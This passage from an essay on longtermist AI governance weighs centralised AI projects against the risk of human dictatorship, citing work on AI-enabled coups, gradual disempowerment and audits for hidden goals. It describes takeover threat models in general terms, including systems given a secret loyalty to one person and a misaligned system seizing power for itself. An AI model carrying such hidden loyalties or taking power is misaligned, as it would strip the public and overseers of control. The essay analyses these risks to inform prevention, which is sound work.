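Longtermists can reply that critics are comparing these policies with a world in which power stays spread out, when the alternative may be an AI takeover. A takeover would be the most extreme concentration of power possible, because humans would have none left. A licence that made a takeover much less likely could protect shared control, even though it gave an agency more power.

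They also worry about people who would use AI to take over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that dictators have always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak a plan or go on strike. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

Suppose a conventional coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but 20 of the plotters, that chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Real plotters influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but replacing people with AI could make a coup much easier to keep secret.

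Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main ways in which this could happen:

1. A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
2. Someone who helps to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain after an army or a government had adopted them.
3. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

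A single AGI project would make exclusive access easier and leave fewer outsiders who could discover a secret loyalty. This gives anyone who fears coups a strong reason to oppose the most centralised policy against AI takeover. But coups and AI takeover can also reinforce each other. A comment in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other humans to control it. A misaligned system might then take power for itself.

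*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a third danger that could arise without a coup or a hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and people have less ability to influence them. Each company or ministry that replaces its staff may be acting sensibly, but together they could leave humanity without influence over its own future.

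*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because people who are losing power may use what they have left to stop the process. In November 2026, two thirds of American voters already expected AI to do more harm than good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. An argument for one also has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The coup argument explains this better than the gradual one, since a new dictator would deliberately dismantle courts and elections.

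### When is centralisation worth it?

A longtermist who takes both dangers seriously has to compare them. Let *t* be the amount by which a policy lowers the chance of an AI takeover, *d* the amount by which it raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship, and *b* how bad the dictatorship would be compared with the takeover. The policy is worthwhile, other effects aside, only if

t > d × b

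Suppose a single project lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 8 percent but raises the chance of a dictatorship from 2 to 5 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project does more harm than good, because it adds 3 percentage points of risk and removes only 2. If a dictatorship is only half as bad as a takeover, the project is worthwhile, because the 3 added points count as 1.5.

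Counting future people makes centralisation look worse. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects a takeover to kill them all, may think living under a dictator is far better than dying, so their *b* is low. For a longtermist, a permanent dictatorship could ruin the future almost as completely as extinction would. Longtermism makes pauses easier to justify, as the earlier arithmetic about delay showed, but it gives less support to having an all-powerful project carry them out.

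Nobody can measure *t* or *d* for a project that doesn't exist. Forethought's preference for several projects depends on its guess that centralising wouldn't lower the risk of takeover much. Someone who thought that Western companies were about to race into disaster could use the same formula to argue for a single project.

### How much do funders spend on preventing coups?

If longtermists fear a human dictatorship nearly as much as an AI takeover, we would expect them to spend some money on preventing such a dictatorship. Nobody seems to have published a total for this spending, but the field appears to be small. Forethought calls its comparison of a single AI project with several a rough research note, and says few people had analysed the question in enough detail. MacAskill's plan comes from a line of research that he doesn't currently intend to continue.

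If 30 people work full time on preventing human power grabs, at a cost of $200,000 each, the total is $6 million a year. That is about 2.4 percent of the $245 million that Coefficient alone appears to have given to AI safety in 2025. The true figure could be several times higher, and some grants for audits or AI governance help against both human power grabs and AI takeover. But a funder who thinks a dictatorship is as bad as an AI takeover and a fifth as likely should have a good explanation for spending so little on preventing it. There may be too few good projects because the subject is so new. Coefficient could make its spending easier to judge by publishing how much goes to preventing human power grabs.

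### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce the risk of an AI takeover without giving anybody much new power. If companies have to publish what their most advanced models can do and how they use them internally, outsiders can notice both a dangerous model and a chief executive who is hoarding one. Legal protection for whistleblowers works in a similar way, because an employee may be the first to see either problem.

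Audits for hidden goals are especially useful because an auditor can use many of the same tests to look for goals that came from faulty training and goals that somebody planted. The auditor has to be independent of anyone who might have planted a goal, so a company shouldn't be able to choose its own auditor and keep the results private. A government auditor isn't independent either if the head of the government is planning a coup. It would be safer to have two or more auditors who report to different bodies, such as a regulator and a legislative committee that includes the opposition.

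Better security for model weights is harder to classify. It stops criminals and foreign governments from stealing a dangerous model, and it can stop an insider from secretly altering one. It also makes the owner's access more exclusive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would reduce that problem by giving several independent institutions access to powerful systems. A legislature, for example, would have AI as capable as the executive's. Each additional user gives thieves another target, so tighter security and wider access partly conflict.

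Secrecy about research has a similar drawback. A company that hides a new training method may slow its competitors and reduce the pressure to race, but outside scientists can't check whether the method makes models less safe or more obedient to one person. The company could show the method to auditors without publishing it. That would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy while allowing an outside check, provided the auditors could tell the public, or at least the legislature, when they found something wrong.
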